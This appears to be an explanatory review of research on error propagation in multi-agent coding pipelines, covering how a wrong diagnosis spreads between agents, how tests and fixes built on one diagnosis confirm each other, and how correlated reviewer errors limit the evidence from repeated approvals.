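Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this effect. Conformity to unlabelled agents fell to 6.7%, and the average effects of belonging to the same or a different group were no longer significant. Current coding agents usually reason before they act, so labels are probably a minor cause of a diagnosis going unchallenged, compared with missing evidence and instructions that assume the diagnosis is correct.

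### How an error spreads from agent to agent

*From Spark to Fire* models the spread of one false claim much as an epidemiologist models an infection. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. In the next round it is

*s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)) *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*).

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The recovery rate *δ* is the chance that it drops the claim, whether through self-correction, outside verification or plain forgetting. The second term covers an agent that doesn't hold the claim yet and picks it up with probability *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*), where

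*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = 1 − ∏<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − *β* *s*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*)).

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. Each of them has one chance per round to pass the claim on. An agent holding the claim succeeds with probability *β*, and one success is enough. In a simple chain, each agent reads only its predecessor, so *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is *β* times the probability that the predecessor holds the claim.

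The researchers planted a false claim in working systems, recorded how many agents adopted it, and fitted *β* and *δ* to the counts. For the chain, *β* was 0.92 and *δ* was 0.005, so a false claim nearly always passed from one agent to the next, and an agent that had accepted it almost never dropped it. If each of the shop's four handoffs passed on the diagnosis with a probability of 0.92, the reviewing agent would rely on it about 72% of the time (0.92<sup>4</sup>). This estimate is rough, because the fitted value comes from systems whose agents exchanged messages over many rounds, and a pipeline may run only once.

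The fit is close, but a model with two adjustable parameters can fit a smooth rising curve even if its explanation for the rise is wrong. The model also uses the same *β* for absurd and plausible diagnoses, which can't be true of real agents.

The model's test for early growth doesn't suit pipelines. It predicts that a small error will grow when *β* times the spectral radius of the network's connection matrix, a measure of feedback, exceeds *δ*. A chain where messages only travel forward has no feedback, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition is never met, even though the error still travels from one end to the other.

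### Whether late errors are beyond recovery

*The Hallucination Snowball* argues that an error changes form as it passes from agent to agent, and each form is harder to check than the last. Its pipeline had four agents. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short report, and a Reviewer checked the report for internal consistency without seeing the filings. The experiment planted 346 false numbers in the Researcher's output. Some were dollar amounts shifted by 15% to 40%.

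One planted error gave Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst reported this as an 8.3% increase, which then became a sentence about cost pressure from supply chains, and the Reviewer approved the result as sound. A GPT-4o judge without access to the true figures flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the Researcher's output but 50.9% in the final output. Nearly all of this drop occurred at the first two handoffs.

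Some of that fall may have occurred because some false numbers were no longer in the text for a judge to flag. In a second run of the pipeline, with a different model and no checks, about a third of the false numbers were gone by the time the Writer had finished.

In the second run, a single check after the last agent barely reduced the share of false numbers that survived (from 60.7% to 58.4%), whereas a check after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. But the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The small improvement is therefore almost no evidence of how well a reviewer who can send work back would perform.

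The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three early checks together caught 76.9%. Passing on a correction was harder than finding the error, since in about a third of the interventions the next agent left out the false number but didn't replace it with the right one.

*The Hallucination Snowball* uses these checks to derive the probability that an error escapes at each handoff: 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The last figure is the basis for its claim that errors become nearly irreversible once they are part of a narrative. But the figures can't each be the chance that an error still present escapes that check, because the checks together would then have caught about 89% of the errors, not 76.9%. The third check apparently scored badly in part because earlier ones had already dealt with most of the errors. Only 24.6% of the planted numbers were still in the text when it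 ran, and it flagged 10.7% of the original total, which would be a little over two fifths of what was left. Late errors do seem harder to catch, but many still can be caught.

The rates don't apply to diagnosis, because the checks compared numbers with reference figures and nobody has a reference answer for the cause of a new bug. A wrong diagnosis is also a mistaken judgment rather than a miscopied number.

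The change of form does seem to carry over. The shop's diagnosis began as a statement about what had happened to certain customers, which the payment records could have refuted. It then became an instruction, a test and a line of code. The reviewing agent saw a sensible status refresh, with no claim about customers left to refute. The complaints and records still existed, however, and the pipeline could have given them to the reviewer. Late errors are unrecoverable only for an agent that lacks the sources, and the pipeline's designers choose which sources each agent gets.

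### A chain in which errors shrank

Later agents don't always preserve errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They split every response into single claims and scored how poorly the claims matched verified facts. In chains of three agents, the average mismatch score fell by about 36%, from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

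Two advantages that the finance pipeline and the shop's agents both lacked might explain this. Each agent here received the original question and all the earlier answers, so it never depended on its predecessor's summary alone. The questions also concerned general knowledge, which a model can partly check from memory.

Despite this improvement, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same chains, so the later agents were not simply replacing false statements with true ones. They may have removed or softened claims, including some that were correct. In a bug-fixing pipeline, this could make the diagnosis more cautious without improving it.

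### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, and reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. The current version of the study defines two separate factors, and 17.2 is not the one that counts wrong answers, so it does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

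The task-level factor is the error rate of the group divided by that of a single agent, and it is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, single agents failed on 47.8% of tasks and groups of independent agents on 55.6%, a factor of 1.16. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the text the agents generate, of how much extra computation is caused by coordination failures. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for agents that debate as equals, 5.1 for a hybrid arrangement and 4.4 for groups with a central coordinator.

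Kim and colleagues say that individual mistakes cascading unchecked produced the highest value. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the design, since the independent agents never read one another's work and a final step only joins their outputs. The trace-level factor also did not help predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination. The study included no linear pipeline, so neither factor measures how far a wrong diagnosis would spread through one.

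Its results on whole tasks are more useful here. Every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, by 2% to 15% in relative terms, though each configuration attempted only 20 issues. The arrangements did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depend on one another, but 57% to 81% better on financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question at the same time. A bug repair that begins with one diagnosis is more like the planning task, because everything after the diagnosis depends on it.

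Kim and colleagues based their classification of the errors they observed on MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Its three groups are faults in the specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. The double charge doesn't fit neatly into one group. The specification was wrong because the diagnosis was wrong, the agents were fully aligned with the specification, and the verification checked everything except the diagnosis.

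## How tests and code built on one diagnosis confirm each other

The shop's test and code agreed because both were based on the stale-cache diagnosis. A test and a fix can also share a mistake when one agent writes both from the bug report.

### What a pass shows

In the usual cycle, an agent writes a reproduction test that fails on the current code, then the same agent or another one changes the code and stops when the test passes. The two results show that the code didn't meet the test's requirements before and does now, but not that the test checks for the fault the user reported.

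Researchers usually judge a reproduction test by whether it is fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. In a benchmark, the fixed code contains the developers' own repair. A pipeline working on a new bug has no such repair, so the agent tests against its own patch. A wrong test can then fail before a wrong patch and pass after it, just as a correct test would with a successful repair.

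A patch that passes the available tests is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. Plausible but incorrect patches were a problem before language models. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study by Long and Rinard of two older repair systems. Those systems could generate orders of magnitude more plausible but incorrect patches than correct ones.

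Newer systems have the problem too. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, an audit of 877 plausible patches that three systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. Generated tests showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' repair, though a difference isn't always an error. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

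### One bug, three tests

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies reproduction tests by whether they can tell a correct fix from a plausible wrong one. Its main example, sympy-21612, is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy printed denominators of the form 1/X without brackets, so *a*/(1/*b*), which equals *a* times *b*, was printed as *a*/1/*b*, which equals *a* divided by *b*.

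The cause was a type check in the printing code that didn't recognise this kind of denominator. The developers widened the check to include it. A plausible wrong fix leaves the check as it is and simplifies the expression first, so the denominator no longer has that form when the check runs.

Tan and colleagues compare three tests for this bug, all of which fail on the faulty code:

- The rigorous test requires the exact printed output for two expressions. It passes on the developers' fix and fails on the wrong one.
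- The lax test requires only that the output differ from the known wrong output. It passes on both fixes.
- The misaligned test requires the simplified form, *c*\*(*a*\*\*3+*b*). It passes on the wrong fix and fails on the developers' fix.

The fail-to-pass criterion rules out only the misaligned test. An agent in the middle of a repair can't rule out even that one, because if the agent had written the simplifying patch, the misaligned test would have failed before the patch and passed after it.

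To classify tests on a larger scale, Tan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 280 variants of the developers' fix for each bug. Most of the variants followed one of four recipes for a wrong fix that looks right: hide the error signal, repair only some of the affected places, treat the test's input as a special case, or replace the key operation with a similar one. The researchers ran every variant against both the generated test and the developers' own test, and calculated

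laxity rate = (variants that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test) / (all variants).

A fail-to-pass test counted as rigorous if its rate was below 0.202 and lax otherwise. Tests that were not fail-to-pass counted as misaligned.

### How each kind of test affects repair

Tan and colleagues then gave tests from four generators to a repair agent, OpenHands running GPT-5-mini. They compared its success on each bug with and without the test.

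| Kind of test | Bug-and-test pairs | Resolved without the test | Resolved with the test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

Fail-to-pass tests raised the success rate by 4.3 points on average, all of it due to the rigorous half. The lax half made no difference on average, even though the usual scoring would count those tests as successes.

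The cutoff of 0.202 is the median, so "lax" here means laxer than the typical fail-to-pass test. The claim that lax tests are worthless depends on that cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, the lax group gained 2.5 points and the rigorous group 8.6. The rigorous group gained at least 5.6 points more than the lax group at every cutoff the researchers reported, so the advantage of rigorous tests doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff.

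The harm from misaligned tests is less certain. The 3.6-point drop is a net loss of about 17 repairs, based on single runs. Results also varied by generator, from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 12.6, and these figures imply an average loss of about 5.5 points rather than 3.6.

### When one agent writes both the test and the fix

Many repair agents write the test and the fix in the same run. Tan and colleagues had one agent do this for 433 bugs, then checked its fixes against the developers' tests and its tests against the developers' fixes.

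| | Valid test (fail-to-pass) | Invalid test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 233 | 34 | 267 |
| Wrong fix | 80 | 86 | 166 |
| Total | 313 | 120 | 433 |

The fix was wrong in 38.3% of cases and the test in 27.7%. Both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, which is 1.87 times the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent (0.383 × 0.277). When the test was wrong, 71.7% of the fixes were wrong too, compared with 25.6% when the test was valid.

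Tan and colleagues suggest that the test and the fix share a misreading of what the program should do. Some of the overlap in their errors may arise simply because a vague report or a difficult bug makes both more likely to go wrong.

In their earlier experiment, the same model had also written tests and fixes in separate runs. For bugs where its test was invalid, 60% of its fixes were wrong, compared with about 28% where the test was valid. The test and fix were wrong together about 1.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments didn't cover exactly the same bugs, but it suggests that separate runs would remove only part of the overlap.

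In 80 of the 166 failures, the agent wrote a valid test that would have passed on the developers' repair. The test also passed on the agent's wrong patch, so the agent stopped. A stricter test might have caught these wrong fixes, whereas in the 86 cases with an invalid test, the agent needed to understand the bug better.

### How faulty code misleads a test writer

A test writer usually reads the code it is testing, including any bug in it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how this affects the tests, using 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes. Eleven models wrote tests from the faulty version of each method and, separately, from the fixed version, and the researchers then ran the tests on both versions.

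In one example, a method should have compared the contents of two pieces of text. Because of a bug, it reported that "abc" stored as a string differed from "abc" stored as a StringBuilder, another Java text type. The model treated this as the intended behavior and wrote a test that required the two to differ. Zhao and colleagues call this a misguided test, one that passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct repair.

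| What the model had when writing tests | Misguided tests | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to analyse it for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Faulty code and a specification that a model wrote from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The specification alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The specification alone, written after an analysis for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |

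Models that read faulty code wrote more tests that required the buggy behaviour than tests that caught it. Both kinds made up a small share of all tests, because most tests don't touch the faulty behaviour and give the same result on either version. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried to measure the same effect by counting every test that passed on the faulty code as misled. Zhao and colleagues found that about 94% of such tests also passed on the fixed code, so the older measure greatly overstated the problem.

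Models that wrote more bug-catching tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90 for the counts and 0.72 for the shares. This may be because a model that follows the code more closely also follows its mistakes.

Telling a model to look for bugs made almost no difference when it could see the code. Replacing the code with a written specification worked better, but some specifications repeated the bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 48 of the 318 specifications it wrote. It then produced misguided tests for 43 methods, 24 of which had specifications that repeated the bug.

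A diagnosis can have the same effect as a faulty specification, because it tells the test writer what the program ought to do differently. Hiding the code wouldn't help a test writer who still has the wrong diagnosis. The experiment doesn't measure this directly. Its models had no bug report and no reason to think a particular method was faulty, while a test agent in a repair pipeline at least knows that something went wrong.

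### How often agents' own tests pass on wrong patches

In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined two agents on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, and Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. They counted the patches that passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the benchmark's tests, either because the bug remained or the patch broke something else. These patches made up 17% to 26% of patched tasks for SWE-agent and 4% to 5% for Agentless.

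Ceka and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that structured validation is more reliable. But their denominator includes tasks where the agent's test never passed, so Agentless could also have a lower figure because its tests passed less often. The rates come from old models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and may not apply to current agents.

A better measure is the share of wrong patches among those that pass the generated tests. Wu and colleagues measured this share on 449 tasks, before and after the agent revised its patches in response to the tests.

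| Model | Wrong patches among those passing, before revision | Wrong patches among those passing, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

With revision, 22 more of each model's patches passed the generated tests, but only 8 or 9 more were correct. The rest of the increase came from wrong patches. Revision helped a little, but it also made passing the tests weaker evidence that a patch was correct.

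Reproducing a bug is also much easier than telling good patches from bad ones. In SWEPatchTest, another study that Wu and colleagues review, the best setup wrote tests that reproduced the bug on 59.29% of tasks. It reproduced the bug and also classified every sampled candidate patch correctly on only 9.21% of tasks. The second measure is strict, since one mistake among many patches counts as failure.

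All these studies use a benchmark's tests to decide which patches are wrong, but those tests have faults. Wu and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because models solved them inconsistently. The auditors found some tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix and others that checked for requirements missing from the issue. These studies therefore probably count some acceptable patches as wrong.

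### Writing the test first, from the symptom

Tan and colleagues propose CoHarden, a method in which the agent first writes a test without changing any source code. Because no patch exists yet, the agent can't fit the test to one.

The instructions for this round separate observations, which are what the user saw (inputs, printed output and error messages, for example), from attributions, which are claims about what should have happened or which component is at fault. The agent can use observations directly, but it has to verify an attribution independently before making it the test's expected result. The test should mainly check something a user can see. The agent also has to name two places where the correct fix might be.

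In the shop example, the two charges are an observation, but blaming them on a stale cache is an attribution, so a test agent following these instructions would have had to check the cache theory before relying on it.

Writing the test first did not by itself help the agent resolve more bugs. The share of valid tests rose from 72.7% to 82.6%, but the agent resolved 61.0% of bugs, compared with 61.4% when it wrote the test and the fix together from the start. Many of its tests were probably still lax.

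Writing the test before changing the code also doesn't help if the test writer starts from the diagnosis. The shop's test agent wrote its test first, but it built the stale status into the test because the plan was about the cache.

### Hardening the test against wrong fixes

The second part of CoHarden tries to make the test stricter, in up to five rounds:

1. The agent looks for the root cause and submits a test and a fix. The test has to fail on the old code and pass with the fix.
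2. A model writes up to 12 plausible wrong variants of the fix, using the four recipes described above.
3. The system runs each variant against the new test and the previous one.
4. It calculates the share of variants that pass the new test but fail the previous one. If the share is above 0.2, the new test has become too lax, so the system restores the original test, keeps the fix and starts another round. If the share is 0.2 or less and the test has changed, the loop ends. If the test hasn't changed, the agent tries again.

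Before another round, the agent sees a wrong variant that passed its test. It also receives a warning that its fix may have the same blind spot as the test, with instructions to start again from the symptom and strengthen both.

With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden resolved 69.4% of the 433 bugs, 8 points more than the same agent did when it wrote the test and fix together. CoHarden cost $0.84 per bug instead of $0.56. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because an agent given five rounds of general advice to review and improve its work resolved only 63.8%.

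Both parts of the method were necessary. Hardening without the test-first round resolved 62.4%. Tan and colleagues attribute this result to the test and fix sharing a misreading from the start. If they are right, hardening does not reliably correct an early misdiagnosis.

Adding CoHarden to the same agent also raised scores with stronger models, by 6.2 points with GPT-5.4 and 7.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. It beat the best competing method by 2.7 and 4.0 points, respectively.

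CoHarden has no developers' test to compare against, so it can only check whether a new test is laxer than the previous one. If a wrong variant passes both tests, the system counts that as agreement, so a test can still be lax when it leaves the loop. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the test and the fix can also adapt to each other over several rounds, which hides errors they share.

A wrong diagnosis is even harder to catch because every variant comes from the agent's own fix. If the fix refreshes the order status, the model would write flawed status refreshes, and the test would become better at detecting a stale status. None of the variants would suggest a timeout. The instruction to return to the symptom offers some protection, but only if the agent has the user's report and reads it without assuming the diagnosis is correct.

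Making tests stricter can also make some of them invalid. During hardening, the share of valid tests fell from 83.3% to 78.9%, presumably because some began to reject the developers' repair. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem in SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. On 53 of the 500 tasks, its researchers had to revise or remove new tests that depended on details of the developers' patch.

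### Giving the test to a separate agent

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns the test and the repair to different agents. The test agent receives the issue and the original code but never sees the repair. If its test fails on the original code, the system freezes the test. Meanwhile, the repair agent writes a first patch without any test results. If the frozen test fails on that patch, the repair agent receives the output and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't edit the test.

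A separately written test can expose a case that the repair agent missed. The first patch for one Django bug was meant to reject arguments of the wrong type, but it skipped the check for an empty list. The test used an empty list and failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

The quality of the tests made a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Tao and colleagues gave tests from several sources to the same repair agent, which ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

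| Source of the tests | Share of tests that were valid | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | n/a | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training in test writing | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | n/a | 69.4% |

The untrained Qwen model's tests did more harm than good, even though a separate agent wrote them. The repair agent wrote its first patch before seeing any test results, so the harm must have come from its revisions, where it evidently broke some correct patches to satisfy bad tests. The rules allowed it to submit a patch that failed a test it thought was wrong, but it apparently didn't do this often enough. Freezing a test stops the repair agent from weakening it, but also from correcting it if it is wrong.

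A single strong model can still benefit from separating the roles. When GPT-5.6 did both jobs in separate sessions, its success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, which the comparison doesn't control for. On SWE-bench Pro, where fixes often have to satisfy more tests, the gain was only 0.7 points. The benchmark's own tests raised the rate there by 11.8 points, so better tests could have helped much more. Tao and colleagues suggest that a set of tests focused on one behaviour leaves too much of a larger task unchecked.

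They also make clear that the two agents are independent only in what they see and what they can edit. Both read the same issue and can misunderstand it in the same way. If both also receive the same diagnosis, they can share any error in it, and requiring the test to fail on the original code won't reveal that error. The shop's test, for example, would have failed on the original code.

None of these experiments gave the test writer another agent's diagnosis in place of the user's report, so they don't show how much protection a separate test agent would lose by working from a diagnosis. But for the test to check the diagnosis, its writer should work from the user's report and the original code, without seeing the diagnosis or a plan based on it.

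## How much several approvals prove when errors are shared

Suppose five reviewing agents all approve a diagnosis. How much their agreement proves depends on how often all five would approve a wrong diagnosis, which can't be calculated from a single reviewer's error rate alone.

### What one approval is worth

An approval is evidence only to the extent that reviewers approve right diagnoses more often than wrong ones. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio,

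P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong),

where the bar means "given that the diagnosis is". To update on an approval, multiply the odds that the diagnosis is right by this ratio. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so its approval changes nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented. A diagnosis is right with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Each reviewer approves a right diagnosis with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.30. One approval therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17, raising them to 12.7 to 1, a probability of 92.7%.

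Now suppose the reviewers' errors are independent, so one reviewer's approval of a wrong diagnosis doesn't make another's more likely. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by 3.17. After five approvals, the odds are about 1,274 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

### The common-cause floor

Suppose instead that every reviewer accepts the same 20% of wrong diagnoses. The stale-cache diagnosis could be one of these if the reviewers see only the complaint and the code. Each reviewer still approves 30% of wrong diagnoses overall, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the independent one. Each must then approve 12.5% of the other wrong diagnoses, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30.

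In general, if *c* is the share of wrong diagnoses that every reviewer accepts and *q* is the approval rate for the rest, *n* reviewers all approve a wrong diagnosis with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change *c*. Here, five reviewers all approve a wrong diagnosis 20.0% of the time, compared with 0.24% if their errors were independent.

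| Unanimous approvals | Probability that the diagnosis is right, independent errors | The same, with 20% of wrong diagnoses accepted by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 92.3% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains the loss as a survivorship effect. The wrong diagnoses that get past one reviewer are mostly those that other reviewers also tend to accept. In the invented case, shared errors make up two thirds of the wrong diagnoses that one reviewer approves and 94% of those that two approve. The second reviewer therefore approves 71% of the wrong diagnoses that reach it, instead of the 30% it would approve if errors were independent, and its approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.34. The third reviewer's ratio is barely above 1.

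From the fourth approval on, the ratio is below 1 and the probability falls. Ten reviewers would object at least once to 40% of right diagnoses, because each rejects 5% of them by mistake, but they never object to a wrong diagnosis of the shared kind. Each further unanimous approval therefore makes the shared error more likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes this effect for measurements in general, where more unanimous support can reduce confidence once a systemic failure is possible. The fall depends on reviewers making their mistaken objections independently. If they never rejected a right diagnosis, the probability would keep rising, but only towards 95.2%, because unanimous approval can multiply the odds by at most 1/*c*, which is 5 here.

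Hardware engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps, which works if either pump starts. If a tenth of operating conditions stop every pump of that type and the rest stop none, the second pump doesn't make the system more reliable. Engineers often measure this dependence with a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from a common cause. The available hardware data suggested values between 0.07 and 0.4. For approvals of wrong diagnoses in the invented case, the equivalent is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

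Littlewood also warns that better components may not reduce the common part, and the same applies to reviewers. If each reviewer stopped approving wrong diagnoses outside the shared kind, its error rate would fall from 30% to 20%, but five approvals would still give 93.9%.

Real blind spots are probably less clear-cut, with some wrong diagnoses fooling nearly every reviewer and others about half. Han models this by letting the approval rate vary smoothly from case to case. In one example, a diagnosis has a prior probability of 0.5 of being right, reviewers approve 30% of wrong diagnoses and never reject a right one, and the correlation between two verdicts on a wrong diagnosis is 0.3. Five approvals raise the probability that the diagnosis is right to 95.3%, compared with 99.8% if the verdicts were independent. The chance of error has no floor in this version, so more approvals keep helping,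 but slowly, with ten raising the probability to 98.2%.

### Effective votes

A common way to express shared errors is to convert *n* votes into a smaller number of independent ones. In this model, each approval counts as 1 and each rejection as 0, every reviewer approves with probability *p*, and any two votes have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means no linear association, and 1 means that two reviewers always vote alike.

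One vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of votes has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives step by step, adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and dividing by *n*<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the share of approvals:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With independent votes it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent votes,

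*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five votes at *r* = 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more votes can never raise the result to 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula and found that nine language models were worth about two independent votes.

The formula measures how much the share of approvals varies by chance, not how likely a unanimous panel is to be right. In the invented case, votes on wrong diagnoses have a correlation of 0.58, so five reviewers count as 1.5 independent votes. All five approve a wrong diagnosis 20.0% of the time, and a diagnosis they all approve is 93.9% likely to be right. With the same correlation but Han's smooth variation in place of the floor, the five would still count as 1.5 votes, but they would all approve a wrong diagnosis 13.4% of the time, and a diagnosis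 they all approved would be 95.8% likely to be right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating a unanimous vote of ten judges as the evidence of 3.51 independent ones, since the formula supports that figure only for the variance.

The formula also assumes that the reviewers are alike. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when the formula is applied to errors, it gives the variance ratio directly only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

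Another mistake is to calculate *r* from approvals of right and wrong diagnoses together. Competent reviewers tend to approve the right ones and reject the wrong ones, so their votes are correlated even if they share no errors. In the invented case, reviewers whose errors were independent would show a correlation of 0.46 across all diagnoses, which would make five of them look like only 1.8 independent votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by calculating the effect separately for correct and incorrect answers.

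### What correlation does to a majority

A pipeline could also accept a diagnosis when most reviewers approve it. The usual argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. The theorem applies when voters choose independently between two answers and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. A larger group is then more likely to have a correct majority, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 83.7% of the time, and the majority in a group of eleven is right 92.2% of the time.

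When voters err independently, only the margin of the vote matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that when voters are right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is correct with probability 0.845. A 2–0 vote is equally likely to be correct, because opposing votes cancel out.

Shared errors remove the guarantee that adding voters makes a majority more accurate. Suppose voters are still right 70% of the time on average, but each is right 77.5% of the time on easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. A majority of five is now right 80.0% of the time and a majority of eleven 83.3%. Beyond some size, adding voters lowers accuracy back towards 80%. A very large group gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every hard case wrong, because most of its voters are wrong on the hard ones.

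Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, found the same pattern for programs that vote on an output. In one of their hypothetical examples, a group of seven programs fails less often than any smaller or larger group.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Ladha with deriving, in 1992, conditions under which a majority still does better than the average voter when votes are correlated. It also reports later work showing that the voters' accuracy and pairwise correlations alone don't determine how accurate the majority is. The way errors cluster also matters, as it does for unanimous approval.

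### Why independent work still fails together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program without communicating. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon contradicted their assumption that such programs would rarely fail on the same input. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that programs written by AI agents failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

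Eckhardt and Lee explained why we should expect this even if the teams work in complete isolation. Let *t* be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all programs the teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs written independently both fail on a given input with probability *t*<sup>2</sup>. For an input chosen at random, the probability is the average of *t*<sup>2</sup> over all inputs, written E[*t*<sup>2</sup>].

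The variance of *t* is by definition the average squared distance from its mean, which works out as E[*t*<sup>2</sup>] − E[*t*]<sup>2</sup>. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[*t*<sup>2</sup>] = E[*t*]<sup>2</sup> + Var(*t*).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than the first term alone implies. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

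Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs. The most common input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. For the other four, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one fails, the other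 also fails about 64% of the time.

The same formula applies to reviewers if *t* is the probability that a reviewer approves a given wrong diagnosis. In the case with the floor, *t* is 1 for 20% of wrong diagnoses and 0.125 for the rest. Its mean is 0.30 and its variance is 0.1225, so two reviewers both approve a wrong diagnosis with probability 0.30² + 0.1225 = 0.2125, which matches the result from the floor formula. The correlation between two reviewers' votes on wrong diagnoses is Var(*t*) divided by E[*t*](1 − E[*t*]).

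The difficulty of a case, in this sense, depends on how the programs or reviews are produced. The shop's wrong diagnosis, for example, is much harder to reject without the payment records. Giving every reviewer the same premise can therefore raise *t* for all of them, even if they never communicate.

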